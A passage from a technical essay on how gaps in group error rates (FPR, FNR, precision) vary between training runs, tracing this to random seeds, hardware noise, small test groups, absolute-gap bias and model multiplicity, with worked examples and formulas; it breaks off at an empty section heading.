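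The number of training examples in a cell can't fully explain how much its error rate varies, though. The training data contain slightly more non-blond women than non-blond men (71,629 and 66,874), yet the FPR for women varied more than three times as much. A cell's share of its own group fits the standard deviations better. Blond men, for example, are 2% of men, while non-blond men are 98%. When all eight cells are ranked from smallest share to largest, the standard deviations decrease down the list, except that non-blond younger and older people are out of order.

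A plausible reason is that the network uses signs of gender when it predicts hair colour. Few men in the data are blond, so looking male counts against a blond prediction. This would put blond men close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the model flips the prediction, and keep non-blond men away from it. The test set also contains few blond men, so each changed prediction counts for more, which must explain part of the men's figure.

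### Runs with identical seeds

Fixing the seed doesn't make the gap reproducible. Zhuang and colleagues also trained ten models on CelebA with every seed fixed, so that only the hardware and software could cause differences. The FNR for men still had a standard deviation of 1.61 points, compared with 1.82 when only the seeded sources varied and 2.48 when everything did. Removing either source therefore reduced the standard deviation by roughly a third or less. These are rough estimates because each is based on ten runs. For example, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.090 points with hardware noise alone, twice the figure for all sources together.

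Developers can force the software to add numbers in a fixed order, but training then takes longer. On the V100, a common processor, this increased computing time by 1% to 85%, depending on the network. On an older processor, one network took more than seven times as long.

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, examined identical-seed training on a larger scale. They reproduced 27 image-classification techniques from earlier papers, 22 of them designed to reduce group gaps, and trained each 16 times with the same data, data order and initial weights. The largest spread in an overall fairness measure was 12.6 points, for a technique on CelebA whose demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. They contrast this with accuracy, which varied by up to 2.9% in their earlier work. But that compares a gap between groups with an overall figure, and the two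 come from separate sets of experiments.

The paper gives detailed figures for four techniques. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest gap across 16 runs, in percentage points.

| Task and technique | FPR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object, with training to hide the protected attribute | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Objects in everyday scenes, ordinary training | below 0.1 | 1.9 |
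| Objects in everyday scenes, with training to hide the protected attribute | below 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Faces, with a penalty on group gaps | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The FPR gap was much steadier than the TPR gap in three cases and equally variable in the fourth. The tie probably comes from how the researchers averaged. In a task with two classes, a false positive for one class is a missed case of the other, so the FPR gap for one class equals the TPR gap for the other. Averaging over both classes, as Qian and colleagues appear to have done, makes the two figures identical. The first three tasks have many classes, and most images are negatives for any given class. In those tasks, as with the men in CelebA, the rate calculated from the rarer label is unstable. The TPR gap changed a lot in these experiments while the FPR gap often barely changed, so it is too broad to say that error-rate gaps are unstable.

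Variation of this size can change whether a model passes a fairness test. Qian and colleagues judged one technique by normalized disparate impact, a measure of how unequally a model labels groups positive, with a limit of 20% that has also appeared in a US legal case. One run scored 17.9% and passed, while another that differed only in its randomness scored 20.4% and failed. Variation can also make a harmful technique look helpful. In 14 of 154 comparisons between a technique and its baseline, the technique was worse on average, but at least one of its runs looked better than one of the baseline's. Of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that Qian and colleagues found at leading conferences from 2016 to 2020, only 11 had used several runs with identical settings.

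### Why experiments disagree about data order

The results of Qian and colleagues don't fit easily with those of Ganesh and colleagues. If sharing the data order were enough to give runs similar gaps, the 16 runs in Qian and colleagues' study, which shared both the order and the initial weights, should have had almost identical gaps, but their gaps still differed.

Earlier experiments on how often retrained models change individual predictions also conflict. As Jordan recounts, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initial weights reduced these changes while fixing the data order had no effect, but Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more. Summers and Dinneen (2021) offered a resolution. When they changed a single bit in a network's starting parameters, the resulting models' predictions differed as much as those of fully independent models.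 Jordan reproduced this result, though it depended on how long training lasted.

If tiny differences between runs grow during training, it hardly matters which source of randomness produced them. Even rounding errors are enough, so removing one source does little to reduce the variation between runs, as Zhuang and colleagues found. In the one-parameter version above, differences shrink with every step. They seem to shrink in the small network of Ganesh and colleagues too, even on CelebA, where it used features that a larger, pretrained network had extracted. In deep networks trained from images, differences can grow. The finding that data order dominates is therefore well supported for small networks, but it doesn't carry over to deep networks in general.

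Large pretrained models are a separate case because fine-tuning starts from weights that are already good. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a 2026 study of speech models, every run began from the same parameters, which rules out initial weights as a cause. The training seed still accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, while how strongly the model compressed the audio accounted for 8%. For gaps by age and gender, however, compression explained about 90% and the seed less than 10%. Turning off dropout left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap. This points to data order, although the experiment did not control for rounding on the graphics processor. These gaps are in word error rates, so they show that seeds still matter for newer models but are not direct evidence about FPR or FNR.

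### Unsettled models or small test sets

A gap can move between runs on a fixed test set even if the models would perform equally well in the whole population. Jordan showed this for overall accuracy. He trained an image network 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and split the test set in half. Among fully trained networks, those that did unusually well on one half did no better than average on the other. The variance of accuracy between runs was about 20 times smaller in the population than on the test set.

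There were two exceptions. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set, and Jordan estimates that the standard deviation in the population would be 2.08 points. The models also truly differed when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Fine-tuned language models can be unstable even on measures that developers usually trust. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten seeds of the text classifier RoBERTa gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 14 points on one dataset. On another, accuracy stayed near 51%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the overall TPR had a standard deviation of 26 points. A classifier near chance can switch between labelling almost everything positive and almost nothing positive with little change in accuracy.

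The most direct test of how seeds affect group gaps comes from *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* by Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021). They fine-tuned a language model on the notes of intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital and 25 medical conditions. They used 1,000 pairs of seeds, each with one seed for the data order and one for the initial weights. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Seeds with nearly the same overall AUC produced very different gaps in AUC between groups, and the results for minority patients varied most.

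Much of this variation came from the test set. When Amir and colleagues cut every group in the test set down to the size of the smallest, the results for the majority groups became similarly variable. A seed's small gap on the validation data (set aside for choosing between models) was also little or no indication of a small gap on the test data, so choosing the seed that looked fairest was mostly a matter of luck. This weakens the case that models' predictions for minorities are less stable, at least in these data. It doesn't remove the evidence from Ganesh and colleagues, who counted changed labels as a share of each cell, so a small cell would not show a higher share merely because it was small.

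The speech study tested the same point in the other direction, by enlarging the test set. With almost four times as many recordings, the uncertainty from sampling shrank ninefold, but the ratio of the worst accent group's error rate to the best group's varied about as much between seeds as before, so the models really did differ. However, most of that variation followed overall accuracy on these recordings, which came from a different source than the training data. The gap between ethnic groups depended much less on overall accuracy, but the researchers could not enlarge the test set used to measure it.

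Two studies of chest X-rays are related, but neither measured how group gaps change when only the seed changes. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained a network 50 times, changing only the data order, and didn't compare groups. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all predictions, and the average range over all images and findings was 43 percentile points. AUC on the full test set of 22,433 images was far more stable. *Beyond Static Bias*, a 2025 study of the CheXpert collection of X-rays, found that gaps can fluctuate unpredictably. But it compared different models from a public leaderboard and simulated variation in the dataset's bias, so its results can't be attributed to the seed.

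Where the groups are large enough, the seed may matter less than the choice of method. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compared four training methods over several seeds and found that, on every dataset but one, changing the seed affected the results much less than changing the method. The exception was Communities and Crime, which had 400 test cases and, depending on the setup, only 38 to 151 positives in one of the groups. On that dataset, the equalized odds gap and the precision gap varied as much between seeds as between methods.

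## How few cases stand behind each rate

In the Communities and Crime data, one group had as few as 38 positives in the test set. Changing one of those 38 predictions moves the group's false negative rate by 2.6 points, but moves overall accuracy, which counts all 400 test cases, by only 0.25 points. This difference in counts partly explains why the gaps vary more than accuracy between runs, whatever the training procedure.

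### The margin of error of a gap

Suppose the test set is a random sample from the population. A rate p measured on n cases then has the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the same model's rate in the whole population. About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the population value, a distance called the 95% margin. The n in the standard error's formula counts only the cases in the rate's denominator.

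A gap subtracts one group's rate from another's. The two groups consist of different people, so their errors are independent and their variances add up:

SE of the gap = √(p_A(1 − p_A) / n_A + p_B(1 − p_B) / n_B).

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, list the variances for the common metrics. (Their entry for precision seems to contain a misprint, with the TPR where the precision should be.) Applied to the example with 10,000 people, the formulas give these 95% margins, in percentage points:

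| Metric | Group A | Group B | Margin, overall figure | Margin, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% of 8,000 | 84% of 2,000 | ±0.7 | ±1.8 |
| FPR | 10% of 5,600 | 10% of 1,600 | ±0.7 | ±1.7 |
| FNR | 30% of 2,400 | 40% of 400 | ±1.7 | ±5.1 |
| Precision | 75% of 2,240 | 60% of 400 | ±1.7 | ±5.1 |

Overall precision and overall FNR are equally steady (±1.7), and the precision gap is as noisy as the FNR gap (±5.1). Precision looks three times as steady only when its overall rate is compared with the FNR gap. Sampling noise is therefore no reason to expect a precision gap to be steadier than an error-rate gap. Not every error-rate gap is noisy, since the FPR gap has about the same margin as the accuracy gap.

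The precision gap and the FNR gap match so closely because the classifier happens to label 400 people in group B positive, the same as the number who are actually positive. If it labeled fewer people positive, its precision would be calculated from fewer cases than its FNR, and if it labeled more, from more cases.

Group B's 400 positives account for 87% of the variance of the gap in false negative rates. Even an unlimited number of additional people from group A would only reduce the margin of error from ±5.1 to ±4.8, while doubling group B's positives would reduce it to ±3.9.

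The formula becomes unreliable when a cell has very few cases. If a model catches all 12 positives in a group, the measured FNR and the calculated margin are both zero. But a model with a true FNR of 20% would catch all 12 about 7% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the normal approximation only when every relevant cell has at least 30 cases, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. The paper objects to fixed limits on the gap, such as 20 points, because they treat a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000.

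They also calculated how large a group must be for the test to detect a disparity. If a model labels 90% of the population negative, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member is labelled negative. With no disadvantage, 35 people would all get a negative label with probability 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for each side of a two-sided test.

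### Redrawing the test set or retraining the model

The margins above cover only sampling noise. Run-to-run variation comes instead from changed labels on the same test cases.

If a new model misses one more of group B's positives, overall accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, group B's accuracy by 0.05 and its TPR by 0.25. Group B's precision falls by 0.10 points, less than the TPR, because that person drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of precision. A new false positive in group B lowers its precision by 0.15 points and does not change its FNR.

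*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) isolated the effect of changed predictions by keeping the trained model, the test records and the decision threshold fixed and varying only how the computer carried out the arithmetic. For models trained on tables of personal records, a single changed prediction was enough to move 30 of 90 audit statistics by more than 0.001. An error rate calculated from fewer than 1,000 cases moves by more than 0.001 when the prediction for one of those cases changes.

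A confidence interval usually covers sampling noise or the effect of retraining, but not both. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for early warning systems, resamples the test set 5,000 times with every method's learned parameters held fixed, so its intervals would cover only sampling noise. One of the groups has 42 test cases, so a rate near 50% for that group would have a margin of at least ±15 points.

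Training more models doesn't remove sampling noise either. The 400 group B positives in the test set may be harder to recognise than group B positives in general, and then all 50 models will have too high an FNR for the group. The average over the 50 runs will be precise but still wrong by about as much as the test set is unrepresentative.

Cross-validation changes both the model and the test sample. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) ran 10-fold cross-validation on German Credit 100 times. Each time, they divided the applicants into ten new parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The TPR gap by age varied more than overall accuracy did. Each repetition tested every applicant exactly once, but the models and the mix of people in each part changed. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that the limited test data have to be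 divided again by group, and that classifiers often learn minority groups poorly. Small denominators alone would produce some of the difference, because overall accuracy uses everyone in the test part, while each TPR uses only the actual positives in one age group.

### Independent and correlated changes

How far a rate moves between runs depends on how much the changed predictions offset each other. Suppose two training runs give different labels to 10% of the people in every cell of the example, including 40 of group B's 400 positives. If each change is equally likely to add or remove an error, independently of the others, the number of misses among those positives typically changes by about √40, or 6 people, which moves group B's FNR by 1.6 points. Across both groups, 1,000 predictions change, but the total number of errors typically changes by only about √1,000, or 32, which moves overall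 accuracy by 0.3 points, about a fifth as far as group B's FNR.

If all 40 changes go the same way, group B's FNR moves by 10 points, as in the earlier example of a retrained model. A shift that large would be practically impossible if the changes were independent.

For m cases, let v be the average variance of a single case's error between runs, and let ρv be the average covariance between two cases. The variance of the rate between runs is then

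v/m + (1 − 1/m)ρv.

The first term shrinks as the cell grows, and the second hardly changes. When two runs disagree on 10% of the labels, v is 0.05. The table shows the resulting standard deviation of a rate between runs, in percentage points.

| Cases in the denominator | Independent changes | Slightly correlated changes (ρ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 2,400 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

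A correlation too weak to notice in any pair of people can still account for most of the variation in a large group's error rates. A bigger test set reduces sampling noise and the effect of independent changes, but it can't remove the correlated part, because models from different training runs do treat the group differently.

Correlated changes are plausible because a new model often shifts many scores in the same direction. When Zhang and Chu ran a neural network that predicted employment with an Apple processor's default arithmetic, 31 decisions changed, all in the same direction, and 27 of them concerned men. The shift was larger when they compressed a language model with 24 billion parameters to an 8-bit format. The share of people it labelled as employed rose from 45% to 54%, and the demographic parity gap between women and men fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. When Zhang and Chu made both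 versions label the same number of people as employed, the gap was 5.7 points in one and 5.4 in the other, so most of the change had come from the common shift. The equalized odds difference followed a similar pattern, although its change was within sampling noise.

A shift in both groups changes the gap only if it affects them unequally. If FNR rises by three points in both groups, the gap stays the same. Even when every score moves by the same amount, more predicted labels will change in the group with more people close to the decision threshold.

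Training can also push a group's predictions in the same direction. Ganesh and colleagues shifted the groups' accuracy by choosing which examples came last in training. This would not work if the final batches changed each person's prediction independently. Their finding that gaps rise and fall together in runs with the same data order is weaker evidence. It shows that the order determines which predictions change, but those changes could still be independent from one person to the next.

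### Whether the finding on overall accuracy applies to groups

Jordan's paper, first circulated as *Calibrated Chaos*, found that fully trained image networks differ far more in accuracy on the test set than in the population. This finding depends on errors on different images being independent. For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Independence also predicted that accuracy on the whole test set would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with an actual value of 0.149. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation in the population would be only 0.033 points.

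This holds only if training runs long enough. After 4 epochs instead of 64, the standard deviation on the test set was 0.56 points, and almost all of it (0.52) reflected real differences between the networks.

The estimate comes from subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce:

population variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × (variance on the test set − variance under independent errors).

The proof holds for any population of cases and any kind of error. An auditor with enough runs can therefore apply the formula to group B's positives alone and learn how much of the variation in their FNR would remain with an unlimited test set. The formula doesn't apply directly to precision, because precision's denominator changes with the model.

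Jordan also derived an approximate formula for tasks with two classes, in which the variance of accuracy between runs is about the error rate divided by 2n. The formula predicted the variation very accurately on 511 tasks made from one image dataset. In the 10,000-person example, it gives a standard deviation of 0.28 points for overall accuracy, compared with a sampling error of 0.37. But it requires that among cases that 30% of the trained models label positive, for example, about 30% really are positive. This can't hold when everyone counted is truly positive, as for FNR, or truly negative, as for FPR, so the formula doesn't work for either rate.

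More importantly, the result may not carry over to small groups, because they have too little weight in the total for stable overall accuracy to imply a stable FNR. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images in CelebA. If their true FNR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, this would add only about 0.02 points to the variation in overall accuracy, less than the 0.033 points Jordan found for a different dataset. Positive correlations within a cell and negative correlations between cells can also offset each other. The method of separating the two kinds of variation still applies to groups, but each group needs its own measurement.

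A few runs are enough for a rough check of whether cases change label independently of one another. If they do, a rate's standard deviation between runs can't exceed its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/m). It reaches that limit only if every case in the cell is equally uncertain, and in practice most cases get the same label every time. In the example, the FNR gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a clearly larger standard deviation between runs would mean that the changes are correlated and the models really differ.

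Some published results exceed this limit by a wide margin. *Persuasion Index* reports a 26-point standard deviation in TPR, which independent changes could produce only if the test set had about four positive cases or fewer. Overall scores can also vary this way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs with different seeds was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark. So small test sets do not explain all variation between runs.

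### Why absolute gaps are too large on average

Noise moves a signed gap up as often as down, so the errors average out over many samples. They don't cancel in an absolute gap, because taking the absolute value makes errors in both directions positive.

Suppose the true FNR in the example is 31.4% in both groups. The measured signed gap then averages zero, with a standard error of 2.5 points, but the absolute gap averages 2.0 points (√(2/π) times the standard error). If the true FPR is 10% in both groups, the absolute FPR gap averages 0.7 points. On average, an auditor would measure an FNR gap about three times as large as the FPR gap, even though both true gaps are zero. The equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two absolute gaps, would average 2.1 points.

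The bias is small when the true gap is large compared with its standard error. With a true FNR gap of 10 points, noise almost never reverses the sign, so taking the absolute value has almost no effect. The bias is worst for small gaps in small groups, and it grows with the number of groups. With ten groups that each have 400 positives and the same true FNR of 31.4%, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 7 points on average.

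Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of group gaps are biased upward, and found the same in simulations of the others they examined, including the difference between the highest and lowest rate. For the variance of a rate across K groups, they derived the size of the bias exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the K rates.

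In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people each have a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups is zero, but each group's squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the groups appear to differ with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias.

Resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data, so an ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't solve the problem. In 1,000 simulations where all groups truly performed equally, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value of zero, even with the correction applied to each resample. After Lum and colleagues also corrected for the noise from resampling, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero.

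Lum and colleagues applied the correction to real data. They trained a model on Adult and compared its TPR across five racial groups and, separately, eight age groups. The smallest age group held only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by both race and age, but the corrected intervals both included zero. The model may still treat the groups differently, though the test set is not enough to establish that it does.

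Variation between training runs has the same effect when the gap changes sign from run to run. The average absolute gap then measures how unequal a typical model is, while the average signed gap shows whether the training procedure consistently disadvantages one group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) treats sampling noise more strictly, using the intervals of Ferrara and colleagues to count only the part of a gap that noise can't plausibly explain. An FNR gap of 10 points with a margin of 5.1 would count as about 4.9 points, and any gap smaller than its margin would count as zero. This prevents false alarms about small groups, but a real disparity in a group with few positives can disappear from the total.

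## Why errors can change places without changing accuracy

Even with unlimited test data, a gap can change between training runs while accuracy stays the same. A group's error rate (1 − accuracy) combines both kinds of error:

error = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

In group B of the 10,000-person example, the base rate is 20% and the error rate is 16%. Solving for FNR gives

FNR = 80% − 4 × FPR.

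Every pair of rates on this line gives the same accuracy. For group B, a classifier with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 60% is as accurate as one with an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 20%. Group B has four negatives for every positive, so raising the FPR by one point adds as many errors as lowering the FNR by four points removes.

### Eighty changed labels

Suppose a retrained model labels 80 more members of group B positive, 40 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and keeps all its labels for group A the same.

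| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, caught (TP) | 240 | 280 |
| Group B, missed (FN) | 160 | 120 |
| Group B, false alarms (FP) | 160 | 200 |
| Group B, correctly negative (TN) | 1,440 | 1,400 |
| Accuracy, group B | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy gap (B − A), points | 0 | 0 |
| FNR gap (B − A), points | +10 | 0 |
| FPR gap (B − A), points | 0 | +2.5 |

The 40 fewer misses and 40 more false alarms cancel in accuracy, where every error counts the same. They don't cancel in the error rates, because the misses are a share of 400 people and the false alarms a share of 1,600. (Group B's precision falls slightly, from 60% to 58.3%.)

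The accuracy gap stays at zero while the FNR gap changes by 10 points. A larger test set wouldn't change this, since multiplying every count by a thousand would leave all the percentages unchanged.

### The rule for borderline cases

Let a group have n members, of whom P are truly positive and N truly negative. A new model labels m more of them positive, and a share q of these m people are truly positive. The model gains qm correct labels and loses (1 − q)m, so

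- accuracy changes by (2q − 1)m/n,
- FNR changes by −qm/P,
- FPR changes by (1 − q)m/N.

If the m people move from positive to negative instead, all three changes reverse sign. Accuracy stays exactly the same when q is one half, but both error rates still change.

We can expect q to be near one half. A classifier usually gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and labels everyone above a threshold positive. Its scores are *calibrated* if they match the share of people who are truly positive, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are truly positive. With calibrated scores and a threshold of one half, the people most likely to change label have scores near one half, and about half of them are truly positive.

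Suppose each percentage point of score near the threshold contains 1% of group B, and a retrained model moves everyone within δ below the threshold to just above it. Then m/n = δ and q = ½ − δ/2, so accuracy changes by −δ². The table shows the effect on group B, in percentage points.

| Distance δ | Group members relabelled | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | −0.01 | −2.5 | +0.6 |
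| 0.02 | 2% | −0.04 | −4.9 | +1.3 |
| 0.04 | 4% | −0.16 | −9.6 | +2.6 |
| 0.08 | 8% | −0.64 | −18.4 | +5.4 |

Doubling the distance roughly doubles the change in the error rates but quadruples the loss of accuracy, so small shifts barely change group B's accuracy. They change overall accuracy even less, because group B is only a fifth of the people. In the third row, overall accuracy falls by 0.03 points while the FNR gap shrinks by 9.6 points.

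This holds only if the scores are calibrated within the group. If 60% of the group B members with scores near one half were truly positive, labelling 80 more of them positive would raise the group's accuracy by 0.8 points.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, derive the same rule for one person at a time. If a person's true chance of being positive is p, switching them from the best possible label lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/n, which is zero when p is exactly 50%. They use this to search for the model with the smallest gap. The search chooses the label changes that narrow the gap most relative to the accuracy lost, until the total loss reaches a fixed limit.

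On German Credit and on Heritage Health, a dataset of 184,308 records, a change in accuracy of less than half a percentage point was enough to eliminate the demographic parity gap, the difference between groups in the share labelled positive. On Adult, it took slightly more than 2 points. These figures don't measure gaps in false positive or false negative rates, and the "models" are lists of labels that ordinary training might never produce. The figures show how much the demographic parity gap can change while accuracy stays nearly the same, and retraining will usually change it much less.

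### Thresholds other than one half

If the threshold is t and the scores are calibrated, q is about t. A developer who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should give a positive label to everyone who scores above 20%. Of 80 additional positive labels at that threshold, about 16 are right and 64 are wrong. Group B's accuracy then falls by 2.4 points, its FNR falls by 4 points and its FPR rises by 4 points.

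Accuracy is no longer flat, but the total cost is. The 16 avoided misses save as much as the 64 extra false alarms cost. In general, the flat quantity at threshold t is the cost-weighted error

t × false positives + (1 − t) × false negatives.

At a threshold of one half, this cost is half the number of errors. A developer who compares models by cost at a 20% threshold therefore misses the same kind of change as one who compares them by accuracy at 50%.

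Balanced accuracy can also stay flat while errors shift, but at a different threshold. It weights FPR and FNR equally, so it is flat when the threshold equals the base rate, as in this example, where both are 20% for group B. In the earlier example with a threshold of one half, group B's balanced accuracy rises from 75% to 78.75%, so it would have revealed the change.

Some developers label a fixed number of people positive, for instance because a programme has limited places. Each extra positive label in group B then means one fewer in group A. If the people who gain the label are as likely to be truly positive as those who lose it, overall accuracy doesn't change at any threshold. For example, if the 80 extra labels in group B replace 80 in group A, and half the people in each set of 80 are truly positive, the FNR gap goes from +10 points to −1.7 and the FPR gap from 0 to +3.2.

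### What equal accuracy permits

Calibration explains why such trades are likely, but equally accurate models must trade errors this way whether or not their scores are calibrated. If two models are equally accurate for a group with P positives and N negatives, and the second correctly classifies k more positives, it must also produce k more false positives. Its FNR is lower by k/P and its FPR is higher by k/N. When the models disagree, exactly one is right, and because they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements. With D disagreements, k can't exceed D/2, so the FNRs can't differ by more than D/(2P).

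*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defines model multiplicity as the existence of equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. The paper proves that two models with the same error rate can disagree on at most twice that share of cases. For group B this limit is 32%, which would allow the FNRs to differ by up to 80 points. Because that is the full length of the line we started with, equal accuracy alone rules out very little.

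*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes a competing model whose predictions differ from the original's for 17% of individuals. If two equally accurate models differed that much in a group with a 20% base rate, their false negative rates for that group could differ by up to 42.5 percentage points. The actual difference may be smaller, because changed labels can cancel out within a group. Black and colleagues still warn that a model chosen for accuracy alone can be "an arbitrarily bad pick with respect to fairness metrics".

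Realistic models cover only part of the permitted range. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method for finding the smallest and largest disparities among models of a given type whose average loss stays below a limit. Its audit of the COMPAS tool found that COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any model in this set. Models with similar performance could therefore differ in their disparities, but not by enough to reach those of COMPAS. The method measures gaps in average scores, which can behave differently from gaps in FPR and FNR at a fixed threshold.

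### Why training leaves the choice open

Training usually minimizes a smooth loss, such as log loss, which penalizes a model according to the probability it assigned to the wrong answer. This loss could in principle change when errors change places and accuracy doesn't, but it also barely changes.

Suppose calibrated scores in group B all rise by δ in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected loss for a person with score p then rises by about ½p(1 − p)δ². Raising a score of 46% to 50% takes a δ of 0.16, which is the 4% row of the table above. The average of p(1 − p) in group B can't exceed the group's error rate of 16%, and group B is a fifth of the data. The average loss therefore rises by at most

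0.2 × ½ × 0.16 × 0.16² ≈ 0.0004.

With an error rate of 16%, the total log loss is at least 0.22, so the increase is less than 0.2% of the total, even though group B's FNR changes by almost 10 points. If group B made up 1% of the data instead of 20%, the increase would be 20 times smaller.

The choice of training sample can easily cause shifts of this kind. When a logistic regression estimates a group's overall level from n records, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√(n × average p(1 − p)) in log-odds. With 2,000 training records from group B, this is between 0.06 and 0.08. A shift of one standard error would move the group's FNR by 3.5 to 5 points, if scores are as dense near the threshold as we assumed.

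D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. In their simulated epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate, so they fit the early case counts equally well. Their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude, and which forecast a researcher gets depends on where the fitting started. Accuracy similarly determines only one combination of FPR and FNR, so many pairs of the two give the same accuracy.

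Underspecification can also explain why many members of a group change label in the same direction. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, changing only the random seeds. Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between how strongly each model associated occupations with gender and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. If a classifier relied more on gender in one run than in another, the scores of many women, or many men, would shift together. D'Amour and colleagues did not measure group FPRs or FNRs, so this is only a plausible source of changing gaps.

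D'Amour and colleagues also compared groups directly in an experiment on skin conditions, but the evidence is weaker. The accuracy of ten models that differed only in the starting weights of their fine-tuned layers varied more within some skin types than overall. To see how much of this was due to small group sizes, they shuffled the skin types among the test images and measured the variation again. For one skin type with 798 images, random groups of the same size varied as much only 3% of the time. For the other three types tested, chance could easily explain the variation. One result at 3% among four tests is not strong evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory.

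Choosing models by criteria beyond accuracy may still leave several that qualify. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work by Ganesh showing that extra selection criteria can't offset the flexibility of deep networks with very many parameters.

### When few labels change

This mechanism depends on having people whose predicted labels can change with little effect on accuracy, and Black and colleagues prove that it weakens without them. Suppose everyone's true chance of being positive is at least c away from 50%, and two models each have an error rate x above the lowest possible rate. The models can then disagree on at most x/c of cases. If everyone is at least 90% predictable (c = 0.4) and x is 1 percentage point, they can disagree on at most 2.5% of cases. With that much disagreement in a group with a 20% base rate, equally accurate models could differ by at most about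 6 percentage points in FNR.

Real datasets often have many more borderline cases. Dai and colleagues considered all models within 2 points of the best possible classifier's accuracy and calculated how often a randomly chosen model's labels would differ from that classifier's. On average, 12% of labels differed on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health.

*An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons a label can change. Suppose three models give one applicant scores of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90, and another 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. Both applicants get two positive labels and one negative, the first because the models are inconsistent and the second because they are all unsure. Arif Khan and colleagues found that more training data can reduce the inconsistency but not the uncertainty. A larger training set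 should therefore make scores move less between runs, but people near the threshold will stay there.

The effect of higher model capacity is less clear. Black and colleagues argue that complex models can be more accurate and still disagree more, because they react more strongly to chance in training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, found that higher capacity reduced disagreement when it improved accuracy. Both can be true because disagreement depends on a model's variance, which Black and colleagues define as how often its prediction differs from the majority prediction across training runs. They prove that average disagreement lies between half and twice this variance. Higher capacity therefore reduces disagreement if it improves accuracy by lowering variance, but can increase disagreement if accuracy improves despite higher variance.

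Models with similar accuracy don't always disagree much about individuals. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia to build simple scoring models. These models add up whole-number points for 43 features, and each feature can move the score only in the direction prison staff would expect. Many models had similar accuracy and similar error-rate gaps, and they agreed on individuals much more than they would in the theoretical worst case. Restricting the type of model may have increased this agreement. The study can't show that gaps are stable under ordinary retraining, because Singh and Castillo searched specifically for models with small gaps.

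### When changes cancel or both groups shift

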